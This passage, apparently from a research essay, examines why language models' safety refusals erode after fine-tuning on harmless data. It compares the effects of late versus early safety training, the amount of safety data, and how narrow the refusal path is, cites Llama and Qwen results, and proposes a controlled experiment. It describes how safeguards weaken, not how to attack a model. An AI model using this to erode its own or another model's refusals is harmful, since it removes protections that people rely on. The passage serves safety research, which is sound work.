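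Lateness could still contribute indirectly. A skill learned too late may rely on features that later training overwrites, as in Feng and colleagues' simplified network. Late safety training might also produce a narrower refusal path than early training would. In both cases lateness would matter because of the structure it produced, and developers might be able to produce a sturdier one without starting earlier.

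Comparing refusal with other behaviours trained equally late can test whether lateness matters. Guo and colleagues taught assistants to answer science questions or questions about news articles, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 harmless examples. Llama's accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, much less than its refusals did, but it had already scored 92.6% before the late training, so the ability was not new. Qwen's results on the news questions are more relevant, because its score rose from 32.1 to 39.4 with the late training and fell only to 37.9 after the fine-tuning. Llama's score on those questions rose by only 1.6 points, then fell by 6.4, to below where it had started. The late gain mostly survived in Qwen but not in Llama, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

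A decisive experiment could extend the equal-dose comparison of early and late safety data described earlier. Researchers would train four models, giving each a small or large amount of safety data either early or late. Each model would also learn a harmless rule, such as declining to discuss an invented company, on the same schedule and from the same amount of data. The researchers would check that all four models followed both rules equally well and measure how narrowly each rule depended on the weights. They would then fine-tune the models on harmless data, using both rough settings and settings chosen for accuracy on the task.

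If recency explains the loss, the early models should keep both rules better at either dose. If dose explains it, the models with more data should keep the rules better regardless of when they saw it. If narrowness explains it, the measurements taken before fine-tuning should predict the losses better than timing or dose, and early training should help only where it has made the rule less narrow. If the settings are the main cause, the four models should differ little under gentle fine-tuning. If refusal fades faster than the harmless rule in all four models, the cause is something particular to refusal, such as its conflict with the general habit of answering requests, which nearly every fine-tuning dataset reinforces.
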